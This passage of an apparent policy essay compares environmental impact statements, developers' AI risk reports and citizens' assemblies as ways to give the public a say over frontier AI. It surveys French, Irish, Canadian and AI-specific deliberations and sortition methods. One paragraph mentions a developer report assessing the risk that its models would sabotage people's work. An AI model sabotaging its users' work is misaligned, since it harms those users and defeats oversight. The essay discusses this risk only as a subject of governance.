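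If Congress did require a licence for each frontier model, granting one would look much more like NIH's approval in *Heckler*. Challengers would still have to show an effect on the physical environment. Their most promising argument would concern a model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, since an escaped pathogen changes the physical environment, as engineered bacteria might. But the Berkeley scientists meant to release their bacteria themselves, whereas a model's developer would be several steps removed from an attack that someone else chose to commit. A court could easily find that causal chain too long. Licensing alone would therefore not produce an impact statement on the risks that most concern people, and Congress would have to require one explicitly.

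### The risk reports that developers already publish

AI developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing how it performed in tests for dangerous abilities and what safeguards they have added. California made part of this practice compulsory with SB 53, signed in September 2025, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of how they assessed its catastrophic risks. These reports contain more technical evidence about AI than any environmental agency could produce, but environmental impact statements give outsiders more ways to influence the decision.

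| | Impact statement under the traditional NEPA rules | Developer's risk report |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A draft and a final version, both before the decision | Usually on the day of release, sometimes later |
| Alternatives | Compares several, including doing nothing | Seldom compares the release with a delay or a smaller launch |
| Criticism | The agency invites comments from anyone and answers serious objections | The developer chooses any outside reviewers and decides what to answer |
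| Leaving out a serious harm | Challengers can take the agency to court | In California, the state's attorney general can seek a fine for breaches of SB 53, but members of the public cannot sue under it |

The most important omission from system cards is a comparison of alternatives. Hansson objects that consent offers people only a finished proposal. A good impact statement addresses this objection because its readers can see what else the agency could do. Readers of a system card learn how risky the developer thinks the model is, but not how much safer a three-month delay would have been or what customers would have lost by waiting.

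Some developers have published more than a system card. In October 2025 Anthropic released a report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work, along with a critical review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible. Publishing an outsider's criticism resembles the comment stage of an impact statement, but the company had invited the critic, and customers had already been using the models for months.

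Governments have also tried impact assessments for AI. Since 2020 Canada has required federal departments to complete and publish an "algorithmic impact assessment" before they use an automated system to make or support decisions about people. The assessment is a questionnaire that produces a risk score, and higher scores bring stricter duties, such as outside review and a human decision-maker. NEPA has no such link between findings and duties. But the Canadian rule covers only the government's own systems, so it does not apply to a private company's training run.

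A law that required impact statements for frontier models would have to apply before a training run as well as before a release. The Supreme Court observed in *Robertson* that an early statement prevents agencies from discovering a harm only after they have committed their resources, and a developer has already spent most of the money by the time it finishes training a model. Years of review would be unworkable when new models appear every few weeks. Agencies partly solve this problem by writing one broad statement for a whole programme and a short addition for each project. The Court also held in *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* that agencies must supplement a statement if significant new information appears while part of the federal action remains to be carried out. Under a similar rule, a developer that discovered an unexpected hacking ability after a limited launch could have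 to complete a new assessment before a wider one.

Developers could fairly object that a full account of a model's dangerous abilities would help criminals. The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in 1981, when campaigners demanded an impact statement on a site in Hawaii where the US Navy could store nuclear weapons. It held that the Navy did not have to publish classified information, but that NEPA could still require officials to study the effects, even if the results stayed secret. Applied to AI, that approach would protect the details of a cyberattack or a pathogen. But the public could not check whether the study had been done properly, so someone outside the company would need to read the secret part.

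## Citizens' assemblies and representation by random selection

Anyone may comment on an impact statement, but those who do tend to have strong feelings, spare time or access to a lawyer. Organisers of a citizens' assembly can hear from everyone else by choosing members by lottery, much as a court chooses a jury. In stratified selection, they adjust the lottery so that the group matches the population on traits such as age and region.

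The Canadian province of British Columbia held the first large modern citizens' assembly in 2004. According to Pope's *Why isn't everyone doing this?* (2026), the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had counted 716 assemblies and similar bodies when it stopped counting in 2023. Germany alone held 58 in 2025. Nearly all of them only advise, and the government or council that convenes an assembly usually owes it a reply at most.

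### From the invitation to the official reply

France's Citizens' Convention on Climate grew out of the Yellow Vest protests of 2018, which began over a planned rise in the carbon tax. President Macron responded by asking 150 randomly chosen people how to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". Researchers observed the whole process and described it in Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022), *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy*.

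Recruiters for France's citizen climate assembly started with 300,000 randomly generated phone numbers and reached 11,400 people. From those willing to take part, they picked 190, filling quotas for age, gender, education, region, type of settlement and job. Amandine Roggeman, a 27-year-old who worked in the arts in Paris, told the broadcaster DW that she thought the text message was a joke (*France's citizen climate assembly*, 2021). Members received €84 a day, plus money for childcare and lost earnings.

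The members met for seven long weekends between October 2019 and June 2020. A transport strike and the pandemic delayed two of them. Climate scientists spoke at the first weekend. The organisers then divided the members by lot into five groups, on housing, transport, food, consumption, and work and production. Each group questioned experts, debated with the help of professional facilitators, and drafted proposals. Between weekends, technical advisers assessed the drafts and lawyers put them into legal language. The members then revised them at the next meeting. Towards the end, any member could propose an amendment, which went to a vote if 20 others supported it.

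On its last weekend, the whole convention voted by simple majority on 44 blocks of measures. It rejected one, a cut in the working week from 35 hours to 28, and approved the other 43, which contained 149 measures. Most blocks won at least 85% of the vote, but a lower speed limit on motorways got only 60%. Macron replied in person a week later, and in February 2021 the members met once more to grade the government's response.

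The French assembly cost €6.7 million, or about €45,000 a member. Britain's climate assembly, held around the same time, had roughly a tenth of the budget. It was also a more modest body, meant to inform politicians, whereas the French one was political from the start, as the Carnegie Endowment (2020) observed.

### Who declines, and how the lottery corrects for it

Most people invited at random to join a citizens' assembly decline, so those who accept are not a random sample. In *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, Spada and Peixoto (2025) found that the median acceptance rate was 4% across the 343 cases in the OECD's data that reported one, and that nine in ten were below 11%. University graduates, for example, are overrepresented among those who accept.

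Organisers correct for this with quotas, which make the panel more representative but give volunteers unequal chances of being chosen. In a town where half the adults have degrees, 200 graduates and 100 non-graduates might volunteer for a panel of 30. A plain draw from the volunteers would seat about 20 graduates. If the organisers insist on 15 of each, the panel matches the town on education, but each graduate has a 7.5% chance of a seat (15 ÷ 200) and each non-graduate a 15% chance (15 ÷ 100).

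With six or seven overlapping traits, finding a panel that meets every quota is a hard computing problem. Older programs added one member at a time and avoided anyone who seemed likely to break a quota later. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used program of this kind on ten real panels. In nine of them, some volunteers had almost no chance of a seat. The largest pool had 1,727 volunteers for 110 places. The average chance was therefore 6.4%, but the unluckiest volunteer's was at most 0.03%.

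Their replacement, called Leximin, makes the smallest of any volunteer's chance of selection as large as the quotas allow, then does the same for the second smallest, and so on. It lists panels that satisfy the quotas, gives each a probability, and draws one. In the largest pool, it raised the lowest chance to 2.6%. Organisers in several countries adopted it.

Leximin draws from a short list of possible panels, so certain volunteers may always or never appear together. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) instead give every permissible panel the same chance. The result is the same as drawing random groups until one meets all the quotas, but their algorithm is much faster. It handled 78 of 86 real lotteries, and its panels tended to contain more varied combinations of traits. However, volunteers' chances of selection are less equal than under Leximin unless the organisers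 use a second version that lets them set those chances in advance.

### What the lottery misses

Suppose one person in 100 belongs to a religious minority. In a plain random draw, each seat has a 99% chance of going to someone else, so the chance that an assembly of 150 includes nobody from the minority is 0.99^150, or about 22%. For an assembly of 40, the median size in the OECD's data, it is 67%.

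A quota solves this only for traits the organisers think of, and only if somebody with the trait volunteers. It does little for combinations of traits. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that the right number of women and the right number of young people may still leave too few young women. A panel of 40 with 20 places for women and ten for people under 30 could meet both quotas even if all ten young members were men. Organisers cannot simply add a quota for every combination. In Spada and Peixoto's example, four traits with five equal groups each, plus two genders, make 5⁴ × 2 = 1,250 combinations, so an assembly would need 1,250 members to seat one person from each.

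Opinions are harder to balance than age or region. The French organisers did not select on views about climate change, and the members were more worried about the environment and more trusting of other people than the public was. The British organisers did select on climate attitudes. But organisers cannot use a questionnaire to measure every reason people decline, such as disliking public meetings or expecting politicians to ignore the result. If people who distrust the government also want stricter limits on a risky technology, an assembly will understate the demand for those limits.

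Small assemblies also misjudge close questions. If 60% of the public supports a policy, support in a random group of 40 will fall between 45% and 75% in 19 draws out of 20. For a group of 150, the range is about 52% to 68%. Several guides for organisers therefore recommend requiring around 80% of members' votes to pass a proposal. The Netherlands' 175-member climate assembly, which reported in December 2025, made 23 proposals. IO+'s *Citizens' climate assembly* (2025) reports that 13 of them won more than 75% of the vote. An 80% rule would have removed at least a few, and probably many. Such a rule also favours the default outcome. If a company may go ahead unless the assembly objects, just over a fifth of the members can prevent an objection.

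### Why the verdict might deserve weight

The case for listening to an assembly is that its members resemble the public, so the views they hold after hearing the evidence and arguing about it are roughly those the public would hold if everyone had done the same. On this view, those opinions are a better guide for a government than the answers people give a pollster on the spot, so the assembly's verdict deserves more weight than a poll, and perhaps more than a politician's guess about what voters want.

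The Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore, one of the best-known advocates of assemblies, argues that ordinary people who think in different ways will solve problems better than experts who all went to the same elite universities, according to a review on democracy.community. The carbon tax that provoked the Yellow Vests is a plausible example. An assembly that included a few truck drivers and rural commuters might have warned ministers about the backlash.

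The weakest step in the argument for citizens' assemblies is the claim that they show what an informed public would think. Spada and Peixoto compare an assembly to a single group in a medical trial. The assembly's result depends partly on who happened to be persuasive, and another 150 people might have reached a different conclusion. To separate the effect of deliberation from luck, organisers would have to run several independent assemblies on the same question and compare the results. Spada and Peixoto know of nobody who has done this, and it would be difficult where each assembly writes its own proposals.

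### The objection that everyone else must defer blindly

The philosopher Cristina Lafont opposes letting citizens' assemblies make binding decisions, even assuming that the sampling works perfectly. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative and Participatory?* (2017), she argues that defenders of these assemblies rely on two claims that undermine each other: that the assembly mirrors the people, and that deliberation filters out ignorance and prejudice. The members think as the public does before the first session, but deliberation is meant to change their minds, and by the last session many have. They then no longer mirror the public, so in Lafont's view anyone who presents their verdict as the people's voice is usurping it.

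Defenders could drop the mirror and rely on the quality of the verdict alone. Lafont replies that they would then have no reason to insist on a random sample of citizens. Experts might do better, or a group that included some foreigners. (Lafont means this to trouble democrats. Where a risk crosses borders it is less troubling, since the foreigners are exposed to it too.)

*Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont 2020) defines deference as blind when people have no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would have made themselves with the relevant information. A voter who knows no chemistry can therefore follow the advice of an environmental group that shares her values without deferring blindly. She cannot follow a citizens' assembly in the same way, because a good sample contains everybody's values. If the assembly votes 90 to 60 to allow a dangerous project, she learns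 that informed people disagree, but not which side she would have joined, since both sides heard the same evidence.

One answer is that the outsider can defer to the majority because, if she knows nothing that sets her apart from other people, she has a 60% chance of agreeing with it. The political theorist Robert Goodin similarly argues that, under certain conditions, majority rule gets each person her way more often than any other rule. Lafont concedes that someone convinced of this would not be deferring blindly. This gives a person with typical opinions some reason to trust the majority, but a translator who wants limits on a technology that most people enjoy using has good reason to expect to lose, and being told that the assembly was representative won't reassure her.

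James Fishkin, the political scientist who developed the deliberative poll, does not see the gap between informed and uninformed opinion as a flaw, because the purpose of the exercise is to close that gap for a sample of the public. Landemore's reply is more practical. Giraudet and colleagues, who include Landemore, list her among the theorists who would pair an assembly with a referendum. Voters would then decide on the assembly's proposals, so nobody would have to defer to it.

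A referendum meets the objection, but most voters have not sat through seven weekends of evidence, so the final decision may rest on the same uninformed opinions that the assembly was meant to improve on. Pairing an assembly with a referendum works only if the public learns much of what the members learned. Lafont wants assemblies to spread that learning by informing and provoking a wider debate instead of replacing it. She warns that the gain may not last otherwise. If only a small panel learns why harsher prison sentences would do no good, a politician can still stir up everyone else by demanding them.

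Spada and Peixoto suggest that organisers should claim less for assemblies. Organisers could say that an assembly brings in people whom existing institutions leave out, or stops an organised minority from dominating a decision, rather than that its members represent the population. This suits people exposed to a risk rather well, because they can value the assembly as a check on the decision-maker without believing that it speaks for them. But it is a better argument for listening to an assembly than for letting it make the final decision.

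### Whether the organisers steer the result

The French prime minister chose the two chairs of the committee that ran the climate convention, and they appointed 13 of its other members. The committee organized the convention's five working groups around how people use energy. As a result, the convention largely ignored how France produces energy, including the future of its nuclear power stations.

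*The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (Courant, 2021) reports other problems with how the convention was run. A representative of the ecology ministry spoke to the whole convention for 50 minutes, while one from a think tank that favours lower economic growth got five. Because the groups worked separately, most members voted on measures they had never discussed in detail. They also voted without knowing whether the package would meet the 40% target. They received the advisers' rough estimates for each measure only days before the vote, and nobody had added up the combined effect.

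Landemore attended the convention as a researcher and thinks the members kept control. She argues that members of parliament also depend on experts and lobbyists, yet people still consider the laws they pass to be their work. The convention's members rejected five of the 95 legal texts that lawyers had drafted from their proposals. They also refused to endorse a national carbon tax, although the experts kept recommending one. Landemore is not a neutral judge, because she later served on the committee that ran France's assembly on end-of-life care, as DemocracyNext's *Politics Without Politicians* notes. But the members' refusal to endorse the carbon tax is strong evidence that the organisers could not dictate the outcome.

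The outcome is weaker evidence of what the members thought. At the first session, 72 of the 136 members who answered a survey supported the tax. They may have changed their minds after hearing the arguments, or the tax's angriest opponents may have silenced the other members. The choice of topics is a greater danger than pressure from experts, because members can shout down a speaker more easily than they can notice a subject nobody has raised.

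### What became of the 149 French proposals

In April 2019, before the convention met, Macron promised that its proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. He could not guarantee the outcome, since parliament may amend or reject whatever it receives. When the proposals arrived, he accepted 146 and refused three: a 4% tax on company dividends, a lower motorway speed limit, and a change to the preamble of the constitution. Ministers and industry lobbyists then tried to weaken or block the others. Carmakers, for instance, objected to a tax on heavy vehicles, and the government left it out of its climate bill.

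Estimates of how many of the convention's proposals survived vary widely. In February 2021 DW reported that the draft bill contained about 40% of them. Four months later Courant counted both the bill and direct government measures, and found that the government had accepted 10% of the proposals unchanged, altered or weakened 37%, and rejected 53%. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) gives the most favourable figures, with 20% implemented and another 51% implemented in modified form.

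Timing explains some of the difference. The earlier counts came before parliament passed the climate law in July 2021, while the 2025 study could include what the government did over the next few years. The rest depends on how much a proposal can change and still count as adopted. For example, the members wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half hours, which exempted many routes. One researcher might count this as a modified success and another as a defeat. The convention got 71% of what it asked for on the most generous reading of the 2025 study and 20% on the strictest. Neither figure measures how much was lost in the half of the proposals that were adopted in modified form.

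The government might have adopted some of these changes anyway, so none of these counts shows that the convention caused them. Averchenkova and colleagues find that several proposals were not part of the established political debate beforehand, so the convention probably introduced them to it. They also find that the government preferred incentives to regulation and responded better to detailed proposals. The government estimated that the climate bill would deliver between half and two-thirds of the 40% cut, and its official climate advisers suspected that the true figure was lower.

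The members rated the government's response between two and three out of ten. In many of the votes, about 20 of them gave a zero regardless of how closely the government had followed the proposal, apparently in protest, which lowered the averages. The members had also voted against sending most of their measures to a referendum, although that was their best chance of forcing the government to act. Courant reports that some later regretted this, and that studies suggested the French would have approved nearly all the proposals. But Giraudet and colleagues found that the convention won little support from the wider public. Both findings may be right, since people can tell a pollster they agree with a measure and still do nothing to defend it when ministers drop it.

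### Assemblies that led to a referendum

In Canada and Ireland, voters had the final say on what several assemblies proposed.

| Assembly | What voters decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2004 | Whether to adopt a new voting system (2005) | 57.7% in favour, short of the 60% required |
| Ireland, 2012–14 | Whether to allow same-sex marriage (2015) | 62% in favour |
| Ireland, 2016–18 | Whether to remove the constitutional ban on abortion (2018) | 66.4% in favour |
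| Ireland, 2020–21 | Whether to widen the constitution's definition of the family (2024) | 67.7% against |
| Ireland, 2020–21 | Whether to replace a clause about women's duties in the home (2024) | 73.9% against |

British Columbia's government promised in advance to hold a referendum if its citizens' assembly recommended a new voting system. The assembly's 160 members worked for most of 2004 and backed a form of proportional representation by 146 votes to 7. In the referendum, the proposal won a majority of the overall vote and a majority in 77 of the province's 79 electoral districts, but it failed because the government required 60% of the overall vote. In a second referendum in 2009, support fell to 39%.

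Ireland's assembly on abortion took up an issue that the main parties had avoided for years. Its 99 members recommended much wider access than most politicians had expected, with 64% in favour of allowing abortion for any reason, at least in early pregnancy. A parliamentary committee examined the report, and the government called a referendum, which any change to the Irish constitution requires. In the referendum, 66.4% of voters approved the change. That is close to the members' 64%, but the two groups answered different questions, so the match is only modest support for the idea that the assembly had anticipated the views of an informed public.

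The two defeats of 2024 are more awkward for supporters of assemblies. An assembly on gender equality had proposed replacing the constitution's reference to a woman's "life within the home" with a duty on the state to take reasonable measures to support care. The government's version said only that the state would "strive" to support care within families. Voters may have disliked the assembly's idea or only the government's version of it, and the result does not show which. Spada and Peixoto quote a newspaper report in which a government source said the episode had eroded faith in assemblies. The episode also shows what a referendum is for, because without one the change would have gone through against the wishes of most people who voted.

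### Effects on members and governments

People Powered's *Impacts of Citizens’ Assemblies* summarises 66 studies from 24 countries. Assembly members reliably learn about the subject and become more confident that they can take part in politics, and those with extreme views can find common ground with others. People who only hear about an assembly tend to trust the government and their fellow citizens more. Assemblies can also help governments by broadening legislators' views or getting them past a deadlock.

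The evidence on citizens' assemblies is strongest for their effects on members and weakest for their effects on policy. People Powered, which promotes this kind of participation, required only three studies to support each of its findings. According to Pope, a speaker at the organisation's own webinar in July 2026 warned that organisers themselves often report the effects on members, and that the studies seldom look at long-term results. *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a briefing from the British research centre CAST, concludes that national climate assemblies appear to have had limited influence on policy so far.

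Shelly Kuhl, who sat on a civic assembly in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2026, argued strongly against its main recommendation, which was to pay city council members a full-time wage. She lost but was still delighted with the process because the other members had listened to her. People outside the assembly who shared her view had no such hearing. An assembly can therefore reconcile its dissenting members to a decision without doing anything for other residents who disagree with it. The council did take steps towards putting the pay proposal on the ballot.

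### Why some recommendations reach a decision

Whether an assembly changes policy depends heavily on the question it is given. Same-sex marriage and abortion were each put to voters as a yes-or-no choice, and politicians who were afraid to move first could use the assembly's verdict as cover. Speakers at the People Powered webinar also thought assemblies are most likely to change policy on divisive issues where elected bodies are stuck. France's question led to 149 proposals, and the government could pick the ones it liked. The question also threatened industries that had the money and contacts to fight back.

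A promise made in advance helps if it is specific and the person making it has the power to keep it. British Columbia's government promised a referendum and held one. Macron promised an outcome that depended partly on parliament, and people could argue afterwards about what he had meant by "without filter".

The recommendation then needs a route to people who can adopt it. A referendum is the clearest route, because the government can't quietly drop a proposal that is already on the ballot. Courant thinks France should have committed from the start to a referendum on the convention's whole report. DemocracyNext's *From recommendations to implementation* describes a different route in Paris, where members of the permanent assembly worked with politicians and city officials to turn 43 recommendations into 20 measures. This makes adoption more likely, but it also lets officials trim a proposal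 before the public sees it.

There are too few cases to measure how much each of these conditions matters, and Irish opinion on marriage and abortion had been shifting for years before the assemblies met. The conditions ensure only that somebody with authority has to answer yes or no, and they do not guarantee approval. British Columbia's assembly had a clear question, a firm promise and a referendum, and its proposal still failed. None of these assemblies could refuse anything by itself, but voters could in Canada, where a government's promise had given them that power, and in Ireland, where the constitution had.

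## What the public has said about AI when asked to deliberate

Since 2022 a Swiss university, an American county and several technology companies have asked groups of residents or consumers to study AI and discuss it. Most participants accepted AI on the condition that people stay in charge of it. But no organiser asked whether developers should keep building more powerful models, or how much risk would be acceptable. Four of the exercises took place between October 2025 and spring 2026:

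| Exercise | Convener | Participants | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| US deliberation, October 2025 | Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab | 202 people nationwide and 52 in Colorado | How should the law regulate algorithms that make decisions about people? |
| Forum on AI agents, November 2025 | The same lab, with six companies | 503 people in the United States and India | How should companies develop and deploy AI agents? |
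| French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | The EPFL AI Center, with the University of Geneva | 40 residents | The members chose the issues themselves |
| Snohomish County, spring 2026 | The county council, with the nonprofit Civic Genius | 40 residents at the start | How should the county government use AI? |

### Forty residents of French-speaking Switzerland

The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, reports in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) that it wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses and received 734 completed questionnaires. Of those who answered, 177 offered to give up two weekends, and the organisers picked 40 of them by weighted lottery.

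The members settled on five issues: the role of the state, access and education, work, telling human creations from AI ones, and responsible use. They then wrote 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for human-made work, an independent audit body, and a task force on cybercrime.

In their preamble, the members wrote that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics". They asked politicians to act faster, and none of their proposals would slow AI down. They also called for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions on their own. In the questionnaire, 63% of respondents had been very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, but no proposal dealt directly with that danger.

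The members left with a more favourable view of AI, according to an exit survey that 39 of them completed. They also recommended lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. Both results suit EPFL, which convened the members. One of its professors, Marcel Salathé, gave the introductory talk on AI and spoke again the next day. This does not prove that EPFL steered the members, who rated its neutrality 9.8 out of 11. But people new to AI can judge whether a speaker sounds fair much more easily than they can notice what the speaker left out.

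No government had commissioned the assembly, so nobody was obliged to reply to its members. EPFL promised to publicise the proposals and explore how they might inform later debates.

### How a county should use AI

In 2025 the radio station KNKX and the broadcaster Cascade PBS reported that local officials in Washington State were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. Nate Nehring, a councillor in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, read the story and sponsored a resolution supporting a civic assembly (also called a citizens' assembly). The organisers posted 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand to social services and care providers, hoping to reach people without a permanent address, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*.

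Accounts differ on how many people took part in the Snohomish County assembly on AI. National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* reports that 40 residents began work on the weekend of 2 May, and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* also gives 40. But KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) counts 29 members, as does Mehr Demokratie. Some members may have dropped out.

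The voting figures fit the smaller number. A proposal needed 80% support to become a recommendation, and 35 of more than 50 passed. One that failed said the county should use AI as a tool for its employees and not to replace a whole department or type of job. It received 79%, which isn't possible if 40 people voted. If 29 people voted, 23 supported it, and one more vote would have passed it. In an assembly this small, an 80% rule can let a single member decide whether officials receive a proposal as a formal recommendation.

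The members recommended that county staff disclose when they use AI to answer emails, that humans always make the final decisions, and that residents have legal recourse if their data leaks. They also wanted an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees.

Some members changed their minds, though the only evidence is what they told reporters. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer, began to give more weight to AI's social effects. Hillary Moralez had hoped to stop the county from using AI altogether, but came to see its value for services such as translation and concluded that stopping everything was "completely not an option".

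KNKX describes the assembly's task as deciding how the county should use AI, "or if it should at all", so in principle the members could have said no. But they learned on the first weekend that the county already used AI for several purposes, including helping the staff who answer emergency calls. One member asked why they were there at all. The facilitators also limited discussion to matters the county controls. Jessica Rhodes, who was worried about the environmental effects of data centres, wrote recommendations on them with a few others in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to attach these as an appendix.

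The county council had agreed beforehand to receive the proposals and respond to them. HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots*, an editorial published before the assembly met, expected the council to explain which proposals it would or would not adopt. That gives the assembly more binding force than the Swiss one had, since a council that must give reasons cannot ignore a proposal without saying why. The members presented their report on 8 July, and the council recognised their work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). Recognition does not commit the council to adopting anything, so the assembly should be judged by how many of its 35 recommendations become county policy.

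### Deliberative polls on a state law and on AI agents

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs, runs deliberative polls. Its US exercise concerned a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions about people in areas such as work, healthcare and housing. In *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the lab reports comparing the participants with control groups of 273 people nationwide and 67 in Colorado.

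The main strength of this design is its use of control groups. If participants change their views and the control group does not, news events between the two surveys probably did not cause the change. The Swiss and Snohomish organisers reported no comparison with a control group. Even with one, we cannot tell whether different briefing materials would have moved participants in another direction. The Colorado sample had only 52 people, and a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

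The deliberation had little bearing on frontier AI, because the Colorado law covers predictive algorithms and not generative AI. Government Technology reports that the legislature had already postponed enforcement from February to 30 June 2026. TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* reports that a separate policy working group, whose members included the head of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, then unanimously backed changes to the law. So organised interests did the final bargaining, regardless of what the random sample had concluded.

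The lab's other exercise concerned AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks for a user. *People Shaping AI*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as the companies involved. Academics and nonprofits checked the briefing materials for balance. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. In discussion they became open to riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or had to ask for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing.

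The companies welcomed these findings but announced no changes. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said they underscored the importance of areas the company already focused on. The lab planned another forum for 2026 with more companies. This kind of forum can help a company design an agent that people will trust, but participants who are asked how to deploy a product have little chance to say that nobody should build it.

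### What developers did with public input

Frontier developers have also asked the public directly. Landemore recounts in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that in 2023 Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles for AI behaviour from about 1,000 Americans. They trained a model on those principles, and in some areas its answers were less biased than those of a model trained on principles Anthropic had written.

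According to Landemore, Anthropic did not repeat this when it published a new "constitution" for its Claude models in January 2026. She reports that a small internal team wrote the document, with contributions from the model and a few outside experts. Landemore is campaigning for more public input, so she has a reason to stress its absence. She also credits Anthropic with using an AI interviewer in 2025 to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. That survey was far larger than the 2023 exercise, but it included only Claude users and gave them no part in a decision.

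Also in 2023, OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and paid them to build prototypes for collecting public input on AI. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support.

Meta's public deliberations continued the longest. In 2022 it brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into online discussions about harassment on its virtual-reality platform. It then held a forum on chatbots with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which helped to run it. The lab's *AI Wearables* describes a later forum that asked 550 people in the United States and India about privacy and AI devices worn on the body. All of these forums concerned features of Meta's products, and none dealt with how capable its models should become.

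### A Harvard audience that became more worried

People who heard about extinction risk reacted very differently from the Swiss. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at a public event at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys taken before and after the event, which asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

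The median exaggerates the rise because respondents chose from seven ranges, and the researchers used the midpoint of each. A fairly small number of changed answers moved the median from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, while the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer as before.

These figures don't show what an informed public would think, mainly because the audience chose to come to a talk about a book with an alarming title. The attendees' median answer was already 50% before anyone spoke. In a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers a similar question, without the assumption that companies would be unimpeded, the median was 5%. Only about half of the roughly 180 attendees completed both of the event's surveys, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

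The evidence they heard was also one-sided. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and Kestin raised counterarguments in the 35-minute conversation that followed, but no second speaker argued that the risk was small. Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The expert group is too small to prove much, but we would expect this pattern if a single persuasive talk most affects people who have never heard the replies.

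Random selection would solve only the first problem. The Swiss members were much more varied than the Harvard audience, and they became more favourable to AI after hearing from an AI researcher. The Harvard audience became more worried after hearing from someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone. The choice of speakers is an obvious possible explanation, though other differences between the events could also be responsible. To learn what an informed public would think, organisers would need a random sample, speakers from both sides and a control group.

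### Whether anyone asked about the pace or the risk

None of these exercises asked participants whether frontier development should continue or what level of risk would justify stopping it. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a citizen jury in Brussels that also dealt with a particular use of AI, distributing electricity during shortages. The Swiss members could have raised either question, since they chose their own issues, but they only remarked on the speed of development.

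A Google DeepMind experiment, reported in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), came somewhat closer by having 746 people help to divide a budget among AI safety priorities. Participants could move money between priorities, but they could not say that a danger was too great for the work to proceed. Google DeepMind's own safety framework does not appear to rest on public views of acceptable risk either, since *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence that the company had asked the public for them.

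The political thinkers Lazar and Pascal ask the missing question of whether democracies should allow anyone to pursue artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things a person can. Pollsters do ask about the pace of AI, but their respondents have not deliberated first. Hendrix (2026) collects five such polls in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*.

The gap exists because organisers ask about things they can change. A county controls its own software, and Meta controls its chatbots, but EPFL cannot delay an OpenAI training run. Assemblies are also more likely to be heeded when their questions are narrow. As a result, nobody knows what people would say about the pace of frontier AI after hearing the evidence. The existing exercises are a poor guide, because someone who would let an AI agent pay a bill if it asked permission first has not accepted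 a chance of human extinction.

### Landemore's three tiers

In 2026 Landemore proposed a way to ask the whole world about AI. With several years to spare, she would organise in-person assemblies in as many countries as possible. Since there may not be that much time, she suggests starting quickly and adding slower stages later:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do, what it should never do, and who should govern it. AI models combine the answers into a draft "constitution" within months, showing where regions disagree.
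2. People from around the world discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
3. Countries hold citizens' assemblies, ideally with referendums, and a global assembly then approves, changes or replaces the text.

The first stage is fast because the companies can already reach so many people; ChatGPT alone passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. But this stage would miss people who do not use chatbots, who are also exposed to AI's risks. Landemore admits that its results would have limited legitimacy, but replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected this. The comparison is not very reassuring, because those corrections often took more than a century and nobody can correct a decision that has already led to catastrophe.

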